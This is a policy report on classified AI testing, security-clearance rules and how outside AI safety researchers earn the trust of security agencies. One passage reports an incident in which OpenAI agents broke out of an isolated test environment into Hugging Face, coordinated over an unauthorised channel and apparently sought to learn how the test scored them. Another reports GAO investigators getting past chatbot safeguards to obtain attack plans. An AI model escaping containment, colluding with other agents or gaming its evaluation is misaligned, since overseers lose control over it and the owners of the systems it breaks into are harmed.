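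The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the government could share intelligence with developers and give them more access to its penetration testing and personnel vetting. NSPM-11 takes up much of this by directing agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's answers. The provision covers companies but does not mention outside safety researchers.

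Under NSPM-11 the Director of National Intelligence must also give priority to intelligence on foreign AI, from hardware to government policy. This matters for safety because arguments about how fast to develop AI often depend on what rivals are doing. A researcher who says that American developers can safely slow down is partly making a claim about how far behind China is. She can test the models that Chinese companies release, but not the ones they keep private. An intelligence agency might know more about the private models, but she has no way to find out whether it does.

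### How the government organises classified testing

In early May 2026, CAISI looked like the hub for this work. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test models before release, including in classified environments. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. NIST did not say how many of these evaluations took place in a classified environment.

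Officials from other agencies can take part in the evaluations. They regularly send feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce of experts from across government that CAISI convenes. An arrangement like this lets someone who knows a secret help judge a model without sharing the secret with the whole testing team.

A month later, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump issued on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

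The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that the programme will have gaps if major developers decline to join. The White House told developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Defense One. Later that month, NSA's deputy director said his agency wanted access to every model, but he did not say whether any developer had begun to supply unreleased ones.

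In August, *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported that the government had also kept the testing framework itself from the public (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). By September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, who runs a think tank called the Abundance Institute, complained that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark that NSA applies to their models. The order does allow officials to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so an outside safety researcher could in principle receive one if an official decided it was appropriate. A cleared person similarly depends on someone else's view of her need to know.

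CAISI's position became uncertain. In *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, unnamed people said officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Officials also told it to take down the May announcement. CAISI continued to test models and coordinate with other agencies. Senator Ted Budd raised the reported halt in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026).

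The halt was either temporary or partial, because NIST published the assessment of Kimi K3 in July. By October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and was again publishing work in its own name. TRAINS was active in May, but its present role is unclear because neither the June order nor NSPM-11 mentions it.

In NSPM-11 the White House also set a deadline of 3 October 2026 for the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI. These were to be "at appropriate classification levels", and two White House officials were to review them before any publication. The wording allows some methods to be public. It also suggests that the methods are largely for checking systems the government itself uses, which is a different task from finding out whether a model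 could help an attacker.

Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence organisation, has a joint task force with NSA working out how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder. Congress has also told the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for public models they host in classified environments, according to ETO AGORA's summary of the law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*.

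If a model deceives its users on a classified network, the evidence will probably be secret, even though evidence of the same behaviour in a company's laboratory would not be. As agencies use AI models more, a growing share of the evidence about misaligned models may therefore require a clearance to see.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. She suggests that federally funded research centres such as MITRE act as independent assessors, which would bring in outside experts without opening the system to the public. This would provide a check on NSA but still exclude independent researchers and small non-profits, which lack the secure facilities.

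### What researchers can find out without a clearance

There is a strong case that the most important evidence about AI safety is already public, or at least unclassified. The central worry about misaligned models is that they will pursue goals their developers did not intend and evade control. Whether they will is a question about software, and no intelligence agency has a secret answer to it. An expert who has read every report on foreign AI programmes may know less about it than someone who tests models every day.

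The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is a good example. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into it from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI published its own account in August, and two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published independent reports. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how hundreds of agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and joined the attack. It concludes that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them.

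To reach such findings, METR needed records that only OpenAI could provide, showing what the agents had written to each other and how they had reasoned. METR almost certainly did not need a clearance, because the records came from a private company's systems, which classification rules do not normally cover. It might have needed one if the agents had broken into a military network, since the government would probably have classified its own account of the damage.

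OpenAI controlled access in this case. METR's staff could examine the most serious known incident of its kind, but a researcher with a Top Secret clearance and no agreement with the company would have learned only what was publicly reported. For work on misalignment, a good relationship with a frontier developer is usually more useful than a clearance.

Investigators can produce and publish alarming results even about misuse. In spring 2026, GAO ran covert tests on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, using a bomb scenario for two of them and an attack on the electrical grid for the other two. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. They judged the resulting plans largely viable. GAO made its main finding public but withheld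 its prompts and methods. It acknowledged that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms.

Researchers without clearances can say a great deal about what models can do and tend to do, but much less about who is using them and for what. GAO could show that a chatbot will help a determined investigator, but not how many real attackers are asking for help. METR could explain what OpenAI's agents did, but it had no way to tell whether a foreign developer has hidden a similar incident.

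### Do officials discount advice from uncleared experts?

One argument for getting a clearance is that officials take less notice of people who have not seen the intelligence. This could happen because an official who has read a secret report cannot tell whether an outside expert would change her mind if she read it too, and cannot ask her.

If an outside researcher says that no foreign state could steal a certain model, and an official has read a classified report of its theft, he should ignore that claim. But he would be mistaken to ignore her view of why the model deceives its testers as well, because the report has no bearing on that.

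A proper test of the claim would give officials the same advice from cleared and uncleared experts and compare how the officials respond. The public evidence is much weaker: it consists of individual episodes, most of which have other explanations.

The treatment of CAISI in June 2026 fits the claim best. The Hindustan Times version of the Journal's report notes that a section of NSPM-11 on AI threats names security officials but not CAISI. But the report's unnamed sources described officials struggling over who would control model testing. CAISI is also part of the government, and its staff can hold clearances, so the episode is weak evidence about outsiders.

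The nuclear classifier is evidence to the contrary. NNSA gave Anthropic's engineers a list they were allowed to see and relied on their skill to turn it into a working system. Some members of Congress have also acted on unclassified evidence. After GAO released its findings in November 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan said that one of the first hearings of the committee she was about to chair would examine AI risks to homeland security. Hiscott and colleagues report that members of Congress demanded urgent action over the Hugging Face breach. But legislators are used to working from public evidence, so their reactions are a poor guide to how an intelligence agency treats a stranger's advice.

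These episodes do not support a general rule. Officials have good reason to discount an uncleared expert's views on foreign programmes or state hackers, but very little reason to discount their views on how models behave. It is unknown whether officials make that distinction.

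## Why do many outside safety researchers lack a clearance?

Most outside safety researchers who lack a clearance have probably never applied for one. Many do work that doesn't require one, and most have no agency willing to sponsor them. Those who find a sponsor face rules on citizenship, foreign ties and drug use that many people in the AI field would have trouble meeting. Some researchers would decline a clearance even if they were offered one.

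Nobody has counted the safety researchers who hold clearances, so this explanation relies on the clearance rules and on interviews with people in the system. LawAI interviewed current and former officials and experts outside government for its study of AI expertise, which is the fullest source. Interviews are good evidence that an obstacle exists, but not of how many people it stops. The government publishes no denial rates for AI researchers, and a rate for all applicants would miss everyone who expected to fail and never applied.

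Some outside experts are cleared, notably those at institutions with long-standing government sponsors. These include federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE, which LawAI found typically have a much higher proportion of cleared US citizens than private companies do. The Energy Department's laboratories also have cleared staff, and the Pentagon sponsors similar centres at universities, including the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins.

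Safety non-profits such as Redwood Research, FAR.AI and METR developed outside that system. They may employ people who held clearances in earlier jobs, but a contractor's employee who has had no access to classified information for more than 24 months needs a new clearance.

### The sponsorship circle

Suppose five researchers run a non-profit in Berkeley that tests whether AI models can break into the control systems of power stations. They want to compare their results with intelligence about real attacks.

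A safety researcher at a non-profit asks its director for a clearance. *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, a post on a recruitment site's blog, explains that a contractor can sponsor only its own staff, and only when access is essential to a classified contract. The non-profit has no such contract, so the director looks for one. But her staff can't do classified work until the non-profit has a facility clearance.

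The director therefore asks how to get a facility clearance. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations, requires officials first to find that the organisation needs access to meet a legitimate government need. The organisation also needs a sponsor, so she must again look for someone in government who wants classified work from her.

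An official with such work to assign could sponsor the Berkeley non-profit and wait many months, or hire MITRE, whose staff can start at once. He may think the Berkeley group is better and still choose MITRE because he has a deadline. MITRE's researchers then learn more about real attacks, which makes them a better choice for the next contract too.

Organisations do break into this circle, since the government does gain new contractors. Jones reports that DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 facility clearance packages a year. A company that expects years of defence contracts can treat the effort as an investment, but a non-profit that wants to read a few reports has much less to gain.

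### What a small non-profit would have to do

The director would first have to persuade an agency or a cleared contractor to give her a classified task and sponsor her. She would probably need to get to know officials through unclassified work.

She would then have to reorganise the non-profit. Its key managers need personal clearances at the same level as the facility clearance, so a founder who is not a US citizen would probably have to give up the top job. According to the eCFR, the senior manager must also appoint a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. One employee can do both jobs, but that is a fifth of a five-person staff. If the non-profit wants to keep classified papers, the eCFR requires government-approved containers, a vault or a specially built storage area. It might avoid that expense by doing all its classified work in the sponsor's offices.

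The forms are then due within 20 days. DCSA returns 67 per cent of packages as incomplete, according to Jones, and says it cannot provide a timeline. Only the key managers are vetted in this process. The researchers who would do the work need their own clearances, which usually take several months.

An agency can often bring in one researcher more easily than it can clear her whole organisation. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow someone from a university or non-profit for up to two years, and may be able to extend the loan for two more. The person must have worked for that employer for at least 90 days. The two sides can split her salary however they like, and a charity can cover the cost. LawAI thinks Redwood Research and METR would probably qualify to lend staff this way.

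These loans usually take three to six months to arrange and sometimes a year. An agency must certify that a non-profit is eligible, and it can't do so until there is a particular person to borrow. The certification is permanent, and other agencies can rely on it.

Independent researchers have no employer that could lend them to an agency. An agency can instead appoint them as experts or consultants, but not to do the work of its regular employees. In 2025, base pay for these posts was capped at about $163,000 a year. Agencies can also appoint university staff to scientific posts for up to 130 working days a year. All of these appointments can be intermittent, so an agency could have someone vetted now and call on them only when needed.

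These routes require only one official who wants to bring in a particular person, but finding that official can be difficult. LawAI's interviewees described hiring teams that are short of staff and may not know enough about AI to judge candidates. The usual filters favour advanced degrees and long résumés, while some independent researchers who have done useful work have only a bachelor's degree. These researchers lack a clearance because they never reach vetting, not because anyone has judged them a security risk.

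### How adjudicators judge a person

Once a researcher has a sponsor and has been investigated, an adjudicator applies the 13 guidelines in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The Director of National Intelligence issued this directive, usually called SEAD 4, as the Security Executive Agent.

The adjudicator must consider a person's whole life and weigh how serious any problem was, how long ago it happened and whether it is likely to recur. Very few facts lead to automatic refusal. But the adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant with a mixed record starts at a disadvantage.

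| Obstacle | Usual effect | What can help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign citizenship only | Bars a clearance | Becoming a US citizen, or limited access to one project |
| Dual citizenship | Does not bar a clearance by itself | Disclosing foreign passports and using the US one at the border |
| Foreign family, friends or colleagues | Often slows vetting and may lead to refusal | Distant contact, a low-risk country, deep roots in the United States |
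| Current illegal drug use, including cannabis | Bars a clearance, with no waiver | Stopping |
| Past drug use | May lead to refusal | Time, abstinence and a signed promise to abstain |
| Unpaid debts or taxes | May lead to refusal | A repayment plan, or a cause beyond the person's control |
| Lying or refusing to answer | Normally leads to refusal | Correcting a false answer before anyone challenges it |

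An agency that badly wants someone can clear her on condition that she accepts extra monitoring or restricted access. It can also waive a serious problem if the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. A rare skill would presumably count as a benefit, so a leading AI expert would have a better chance than an ordinary applicant with the same record.

### Citizenship

Clearance holders must be U.S. citizens, a rule that ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* traces to the 1995 order on access to classified information. This rule excludes a large part of the AI field. Non-citizens received 59 per cent of the AI-related doctorates that American institutions awarded in 2022, according to a White House report cited by LawAI.

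That percentage is only a rough guide to outside safety researchers. Some of those graduates have since become citizens or left the country, and many safety researchers have no doctorate. LawAI also suggests that non-profit staff may be more likely to be citizens than researchers at large technology companies, because small organisations struggle to sponsor visas. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts the share of top AI researchers originally from China at nearly 50 per cent by some measures. But that figure is based on where researchers took their first degree, so it doesn't show how many Chinese citizens work in American laboratories.

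A foreign citizen can sometimes see classified material under a Limited Access Authorization. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* explains that this is not a clearance. It covers one programme or project, goes no higher than Secret, and ends when the project does.

The conditions are strict. A Defense Department checklist reproduced on STIG Viewer (2025) requires the foreigner to have an unusual skill that the department urgently needs for a specific purpose. There must also be no available US citizen who has a clearance or could get one, and the foreigner must not represent a foreign government or other entity. A Canadian who invented a method for reading a model's internal workings might qualify if nobody else could apply it. One who is among the hundred best people at testing models probably would not, because the department could find an American to do the job.

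Even the Canadian inventor could not see Top Secret material, which probably includes much of the best intelligence on foreign AI programmes. The department also doesn't allow interim access while it considers the request, so the authorisation would help in an emergency only if someone had applied for it beforehand.

Britain is more flexible about nationality. Foreign citizenship alone does not rule out a Security Check clearance there, although some posts are open only to British nationals. Residence tends to matter more, because officials need records they can check. They usually look for about five years' residence in the country for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. A German researcher who has lived in London for six years might therefore get a Security Check clearance, while a German researcher in San Francisco could not get a clearance.

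### Foreign family and colleagues

A US citizen with foreign relatives can get a clearance. The guidelines treat contact with a foreign relative, friend or colleague as a problem only if it creates a heightened risk that someone could pressure, manipulate or exploit the applicant. Adjudicators look at the country concerned and at how close the relationship is. A co-author in Toronto whom the applicant emails twice a year should matter very little, but parents in Beijing matter much more because the Chinese government could threaten them.

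AI researchers' many foreign contacts slow down vetting but would seldom justify a refusal. Some researchers also share houses with colleagues, and the guidelines list shared living quarters as a possible concern if the arrangement increases the risk of foreign pressure.

Paid or voluntary work for a foreign employer can also raise a concern. So can work for an organisation, American or foreign, that analyses or publishes material on defence, foreign affairs or "protected technology". Read literally, that includes most think tanks that write about AI and national security. An applicant can resolve the concern by giving up the work, or if a security office reviews it and finds no conflict with her duties. That review matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to keep her job while advising the government part-time.

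### The restrictions of June 2026

Foreign researchers can also lose access to unclassified AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including inside the United States. American export rules generally don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so the requirement didn't cover them, even though they usually can't get a clearance without citizenship.

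Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the company suspended both models for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began to restore access.

The episode lasted only 18 days, but it matters for safety research because much of that work depends on access to models. A Canadian who studies deception in Fable 5 needs no clearance, but she could not use the model during that time, and neither could American researchers. The settlement covered only these two models, so the department could do the same to another developer.

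Officials had considered such a step before. The news service cites reporting by The Information that they had discussed barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected. The White House's NSPM-11, signed a week before the Commerce Department's letter, listed help with vetting staff among the things agencies could do for AI companies.

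Export controls can create a related problem for outside testers. A test of whether a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack may produce controlled information, which the person running the test will see. If that person is a foreigner, the developer may need a licence even when the model itself is unrestricted. A cautious company could respond by choosing only American testers.

### Drugs, money and candour

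Agencies cannot clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. Congress passed this ban, known as the Bond Amendment, in 2008, and agency heads cannot waive it. The ban covers cannabis, even in states that have legalised it.

In April 2026 the Justice Department moved some medical cannabis to a less restricted federal category. This made no practical difference to clearances, according to *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The clearance guidelines cover drugs in all five federal categories, so they still apply to medical cannabis. A researcher in California who takes it legally under state law would have to stop before an agency could clear her.

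Past cannabis use is relevant but not decisive, according to a decision published by DOHA, the Pentagon office that hears contractors' clearance cases. An applicant can point to the time that has passed, show that she has stopped, and sign a statement that any future use is grounds for losing her clearance. This doesn't always work. In March 2026, an administrative judge refused a clearance to an applicant who had not overcome concerns about drug use (Borgstrom, 2026). The applicant had no lawyer and had waited seven months since the department set out its concerns.

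Agencies apply the same guidelines differently. Experts told LawAI that some agencies have almost no tolerance for past drug use, while others disregard use from several years ago. Waivers seem to follow no consistent standard, sometimes even within one agency. LawAI believes the rules deter people from places such as Silicon Valley, where it says drug use is more common. Some of these people may underestimate their chances, since an applicant who stopped using drugs years ago could well succeed at a lenient agency.

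Money is probably a smaller obstacle. Student loans are not a problem if the borrower keeps up the payments. The guidelines target people who ignore debts, fail to file tax returns or live beyond their means. Unexplained wealth is also a concern, but someone who made a fortune from shares in an AI company can produce records showing where it came from. A freelance researcher who lives on irregular grants and has fallen behind on her taxes would have more to explain.

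Lying about any of this is usually worse than the original problem, because an applicant who deliberately hides something gives the adjudicator reason to doubt everything else she has said. A researcher who admits taking psychedelics in graduate school is in a better position than one who denies it, even if the denial would have been hard to disprove. An applicant who has lied can limit the damage by correcting her answer promptly, before an investigator confronts her.

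### Leaks and unauthorised hacking

Two other guidelines could cause trouble for safety researchers in particular. One concerns protected information, which includes a company's secrets as well as the government's. Many safety researchers would admire a former employee of a frontier developer who broke a confidentiality agreement to warn the public about a dangerous model, but an adjudicator might see someone who broke a promise of secrecy on her own judgment.

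The guidelines make no exception for leaks in the public interest, although the adjudicator must consider the leaker's motive. A willingness to speak out makes someone valuable as an independent critic, but it can also make her look like a risk.

The other guideline covers computer misuse, including unauthorised entry into a system. Testing a model's hacking skills with the owner's permission doesn't raise a concern under it, but testers or their AI agents sometimes go further than agreed. The guidelines make allowance for an accident that the person promptly reported and tried to fix. They don't mention AI agents, so an adjudicator would have to decide how far a researcher is to blame for what her agent did.

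### Shares and outside jobs

Conflict-of-interest rules, though separate from vetting, can prevent an agency from hiring someone it would otherwise have sponsored for a clearance. Federal criminal law bars agency employees from working on matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or outside employer.

An outside safety researcher may have once worked for a frontier developer and kept her shares. If so, she could not help the government decide whether to restrict that company's models. Selling the shares might solve the problem, but few people would want to do that for a few weeks of service. Stock options count from the day a person receives them, even if she can't use them yet. This restriction also applies to staff at non-profits. A researcher on loan from METR, for example, could not help an agency decide whether to give METR a contract.

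The rules are less strict for special government employees, who serve for no more than 130 days in any 365. The agency must estimate the number of days in good faith before they start. They can keep their outside salary and have more freedom than regular employees to earn money from teaching, speaking and writing. They still cannot work on matters that affect their own finances.

Some restrictions continue after a researcher leaves a government post. She can never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a research programme, that she worked on substantially as an official. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers interpret this rule cautiously and advise returning staff that they can't work on the same matter at all. A researcher who helped an agency assess a model might then be unable to continue her own project on that model.

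The loan scheme excludes employees of all for-profit companies, even public benefit corporations, which have a stated social purpose. This rules out staff at Anthropic and at any small safety-testing firm set up as a business. Such a firm could become a contractor instead, which would free its staff from most of the personal conflict-of-interest rules. But it would then generally need a facility clearance and a sponsor to request one.

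### Researchers who would rather not

Some researchers could get a clearance but don't want the work that comes with it. There seems to be no survey of how many feel this way.

Pay is the best-documented reason. LawAI notes that top researchers at frontier companies can earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal salaries stop at six. The gap is smaller for people at non-profits and universities, so pay probably explains why company staff stay out of government better than it explains why outside safety researchers do.

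Location matters because classified work has to be done in secure buildings, often far from where AI researchers live. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota for a secret project to build advanced AI would join a start-up instead. That hypothetical project would demand far more of people than a few days a month in a government office.

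Academics and independent researchers build their reputations by publishing, so a year of classified work may leave them with nothing to show a future employer. Some may also worry about the duties that last after a clearance ends.

Others object to helping the military at all. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google chose not to renew the contract. Safety researchers may see things differently from Google employees, especially if they think the government needs better advice about dangerous models, but those who expect their tests to help build better weapons have a clear reason to refuse to help.

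### Should the rules be looser?

The strongest argument for strict rules is that a single insider can do great harm. AI Frontiers describes foreign espionage organisations with more than 1,000 staff, including people who recruit agents inside their targets. Such an organisation would be very interested in an AI expert who has access to American secrets and whose parents it can threaten, so she could be a risk even if she is loyal.

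Strict vetting has limits too. Edward Snowden held a clearance when he took a huge number of documents from the National Security Agency in 2013. The agency responded partly by watching its staff more closely and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. If such controls work well, the government can accept somewhat more risk in deciding whom to admit, but they work less well against an expert who remembers what she has read.

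The instruction to resolve all doubts in favour of security makes most sense when a rejected applicant is easy to replace. An agency loses very little by turning down one of a thousand qualified accountants, but if it turns down one of the twenty people who understand a particular kind of model failure, it may misjudge that failure and never find out. Officials are more likely to take the blame for clearing a spy than for excluding an expert, so they have good reason to be more cautious than the country's interests require.

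The case for change is strongest on past drug use. LawAI recommends that agencies agree on common standards, look back over fewer years and grant more waivers to people with critical skills who pose little risk. Illegal drug use shows a willingness to break rules, but someone who last smoked cannabis three years ago is probably not much more likely to betray secrets than someone who stopped six years ago. Agencies could make these changes themselves, but only Congress can lift the ban on current users.

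Relaxing the citizenship rule would be riskier, particularly for the most sensitive intelligence. A smaller step would be to let agencies grant limited access to a foreign expert who is clearly better than the available Americans, even if others could do the work. The candour rule should stay as it is, because investigators can't do their job if applicants lie to them.

None of this would help the five researchers in Berkeley, who could all be US citizens with clean records and still have no sponsor. An agency could solve that problem without lowering any standard by bringing one of them in for a few weeks a year, asking a cleared contractor to take the group on for a classified project, or including them in a reserve of experts like the one LawAI proposes. But an official would first have to know the group exists and believe its advice is worth the trouble.

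## How do outside experts earn the trust of security agencies, and how do they lose it?

Outside experts mostly earn the trust of security agencies by doing useful work for them over several years and keeping quiet about what they learn. Having someone inside vouch for them helps a great deal. They can lose that trust by lying or breaking a confidence, but also by disagreeing with powerful officials. Robert Oppenheimer, Chris Krebs and Anthropic all lost it after years of valued service.

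### What officials look for

Nobody seems to have measured what makes intelligence officials trust outside scientists. The evidence is mostly memoirs and individual episodes, and fewer of the memoirs are by people whose advice officials ignored.

Discretion matters even when no classified information is shared. An official who asks for advice reveals what her agency is worried about, so she needs to know that the adviser won't repeat her question to a reporter. Advisers can sometimes disagree with the government in public and still keep its confidences. The physicist Richard Garwin led a confidential White House review of a planned supersonic airliner in 1969, and the next year he testified to Congress against the aircraft without disclosing the review. He continued to advise the government for decades. But in 1973 President Nixon abolished the science committee Garwin had served on, and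 historians often cite its members' public dissent as one reason.

Officials also want work they can use, such as the nuclear classifier that NNSA and Anthropic began building together after NNSA had spent a year testing Anthropic's models. A general essay on the dangers of AI may be correct but give an official nothing to act on.

Most officials cannot judge for themselves whether someone understands neural networks, so they ask a colleague they trust. This shortcut is reasonable, but it favours experts who already know people in government.

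Finally, an adviser has to know how agencies decide. Someone who urges the NSA to restrict foreign access to a model is asking the wrong agency, because the Commerce Department handles export controls. Good advice can also arrive too late to affect a budget or a contract.

### How JASON works

JASON is a group of academic scientists that has advised the US government since about 1960. It began as a way to bring a younger generation into the kind of defence work that physicists had done in the Second World War. During the Vietnam War it proposed an electronic barrier to detect North Vietnamese troops and supplies moving south. In 2017 it reported to the Pentagon on AI research.

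The group had about 60 members in 2019, according to an NPR report carried by WAMC. Existing members choose new ones, who need clearances to work on its secret studies. Every newcomer therefore has colleagues who will vouch for her scientific ability, which security vetting does not assess.

Choosing its own members also helps JASON stay independent. In 2002 its main sponsor, DARPA, wanted it to accept three members DARPA had picked. JASON refused and DARPA withdrew its support, but a more senior Pentagon office took over the contract.

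An official quoted in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) said that MITRE, the non-profit that manages JASON, held a five-year contract with the Office of the Secretary of Defense. That contract did not pay for any particular study, so an agency that wanted one added a task order, in effect a small contract of its own. The CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office and even the Census Bureau have all used the group.

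This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty the five researchers in Berkeley faced. A professor who joins JASON works under MITRE's contract, so she does not have to find a separate sponsor for each study or persuade her university to seek a facility clearance.

JASON members meet in the spring and do most of their work over the summer. They hear from officials, work on the problem together and write a report for the agency that paid for the study. The agency then largely controls who reads it, even if nothing in it is secret. Aftergood reports that the Agriculture Department refused to release an unclassified JASON study of crop production.

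There seems to be no published figure for how long newcomers take to become useful. But with one main session a year, a scientist who needed two studies to learn how an agency works could not contribute fully until her third summer. That is far longer than the roughly eight months a contractor's employee waits for a Top Secret clearance.

### The end of the Pentagon contract

JASON nearly closed in 2019. The Pentagon had begun arranging a new five-year contract the previous November and had asked for bids. On 28 March, days before the old contract expired, it cancelled the competition. It offered to pay for a single study instead, without the structure that let other agencies commission their own.

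The Pentagon said its requirements had changed. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOD Advisory Panel Disbanded* also cites media reports that the department wanted to save money and objected to the contract's open-ended form. The saving would have been small, since Exchange Monitor put the whole JASON contract at about $6 million in the 2017 fiscal year, including work for other agencies. Aftergood saw the decision as part of a wider move against independent scientific advice, and noted that the Navy had recently ended its own research advisory committee.

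No one has publicly shown that the Pentagon doubted JASON's discretion or competence. Defense News reported that the department had not ruled out using the group again.

International Business Times reported a warning from Ellen Williams, JASON's vice chair, that the group might effectively disband and be unable to recover. NNSA, which had three studies under way or planned on ageing plutonium, the detection of nuclear explosions and the cybersecurity of operating equipment, then stepped in. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) reports that NNSA gave JASON a contract until the end of January 2020. Members of both parties in Congress also protested (Aftergood, *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*, 2019). NNSA later extended its $5 million deal by up to a year while the Pentagon tried to restore the old arrangement (Defense Daily,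 *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*).

JASON survived because another agency needed its unfinished work and could pay for it quickly. An expert who relies on a single supportive official has no such protection if that official retires or loses her budget.

JASON is still at work, and its findings do not always suit its clients. In March 2026 it completed *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a study Congress had ordered on the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons. According to Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, JASON concluded that the changes in the cores so far cast no doubt on how the weapons perform. It still encouraged NNSA to keep developing the capacity to make new cores.

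NNSA tried to withhold the unclassified summary, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), but the full summary came out in August. The Union, which disputes that new cores are urgently needed, says the findings weaken NNSA's case. The attempt to withhold the summary suggests that an agency may value its advisers and still not want their findings made public.

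### Can a company or non-profit borrow standing?

AI developers have tried to shorten this process by recruiting people whom officials already trust. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. Anthropic launched a national security advisory council in August 2025, and its members include David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. These appointments appear in The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, a Reuters report on AI companies' growing demand for former intelligence officers.

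Many of the less prominent hires are counter-intelligence staff, whom companies usually pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year to catch spies and stop employees from stealing secrets. Board members and senior advisers can do more to build relations with government, because they know which official handles a problem and that official will probably return their calls.

There is little evidence that the standing of Anthropic's council members passes to the company's researchers. NNSA started testing Claude more than a year before Anthropic created the council, so the council cannot explain how that partnership began. A former CIA official can introduce a researcher to an analyst, but the analyst still has to decide whether the researcher needs to know a particular secret. A well-placed adviser may have been decisive in some cases, but the public would be unlikely to hear of them.

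An organization that borrows standing from a former security official can also lose public trust. After Nakasone joined OpenAI's board, Edward Snowden told people never to trust the company. Snowden was not a neutral judge of a former NSA director, but a safety group that depends on public confidence would have reason to worry about similar reactions.

Non-profits can also recruit former officials. They cannot match the companies' salaries, but a retired official might join a board or give a few days a month for little pay. In 2022 RAND chose Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' advanced research organisation, as its chief executive. RAND's existing work for agencies let it use his contacts. A small non-profit could get introductions from a former official, but its researchers would then have to produce something useful.

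### Three cases of lost trust

Officials usually justify withdrawing trust by citing conduct or security, even when they also disagree with the person or company over policy. The two kinds of reason overlapped in all three cases below.

| Case | Conduct officials cited | The disagreement | Security ground | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oppenheimer, 1954 | Lies to security officers and Communist associations | Whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb | Poor character and judgement | Clearance withheld, decision vacated in 2022 |
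| Krebs and SentinelOne, 2025 | Alleged censorship while in office | Whether the 2020 election was secure | Access might not serve the national interest | Krebs's clearance revoked, colleagues' suspended for review |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Hostility in the press and questions about a military operation | Whether the Pentagon could use Claude for any lawful purpose | Claude might not work as the military expected | One designation struck down, another upheld |

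### Robert Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He later chaired the main advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then responsible for nuclear weapons. In 1949 his committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead with the weapon.

In late 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended his clearance, and a three-man board heard the case the following spring. The charges included his ties to Communists before and during the war, lies he had told security officers in 1943 about an attempt to obtain information for the Soviet Union, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

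The board found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one. Its majority cited his character and associations, and denied that his views on the hydrogen bomb had played a part.

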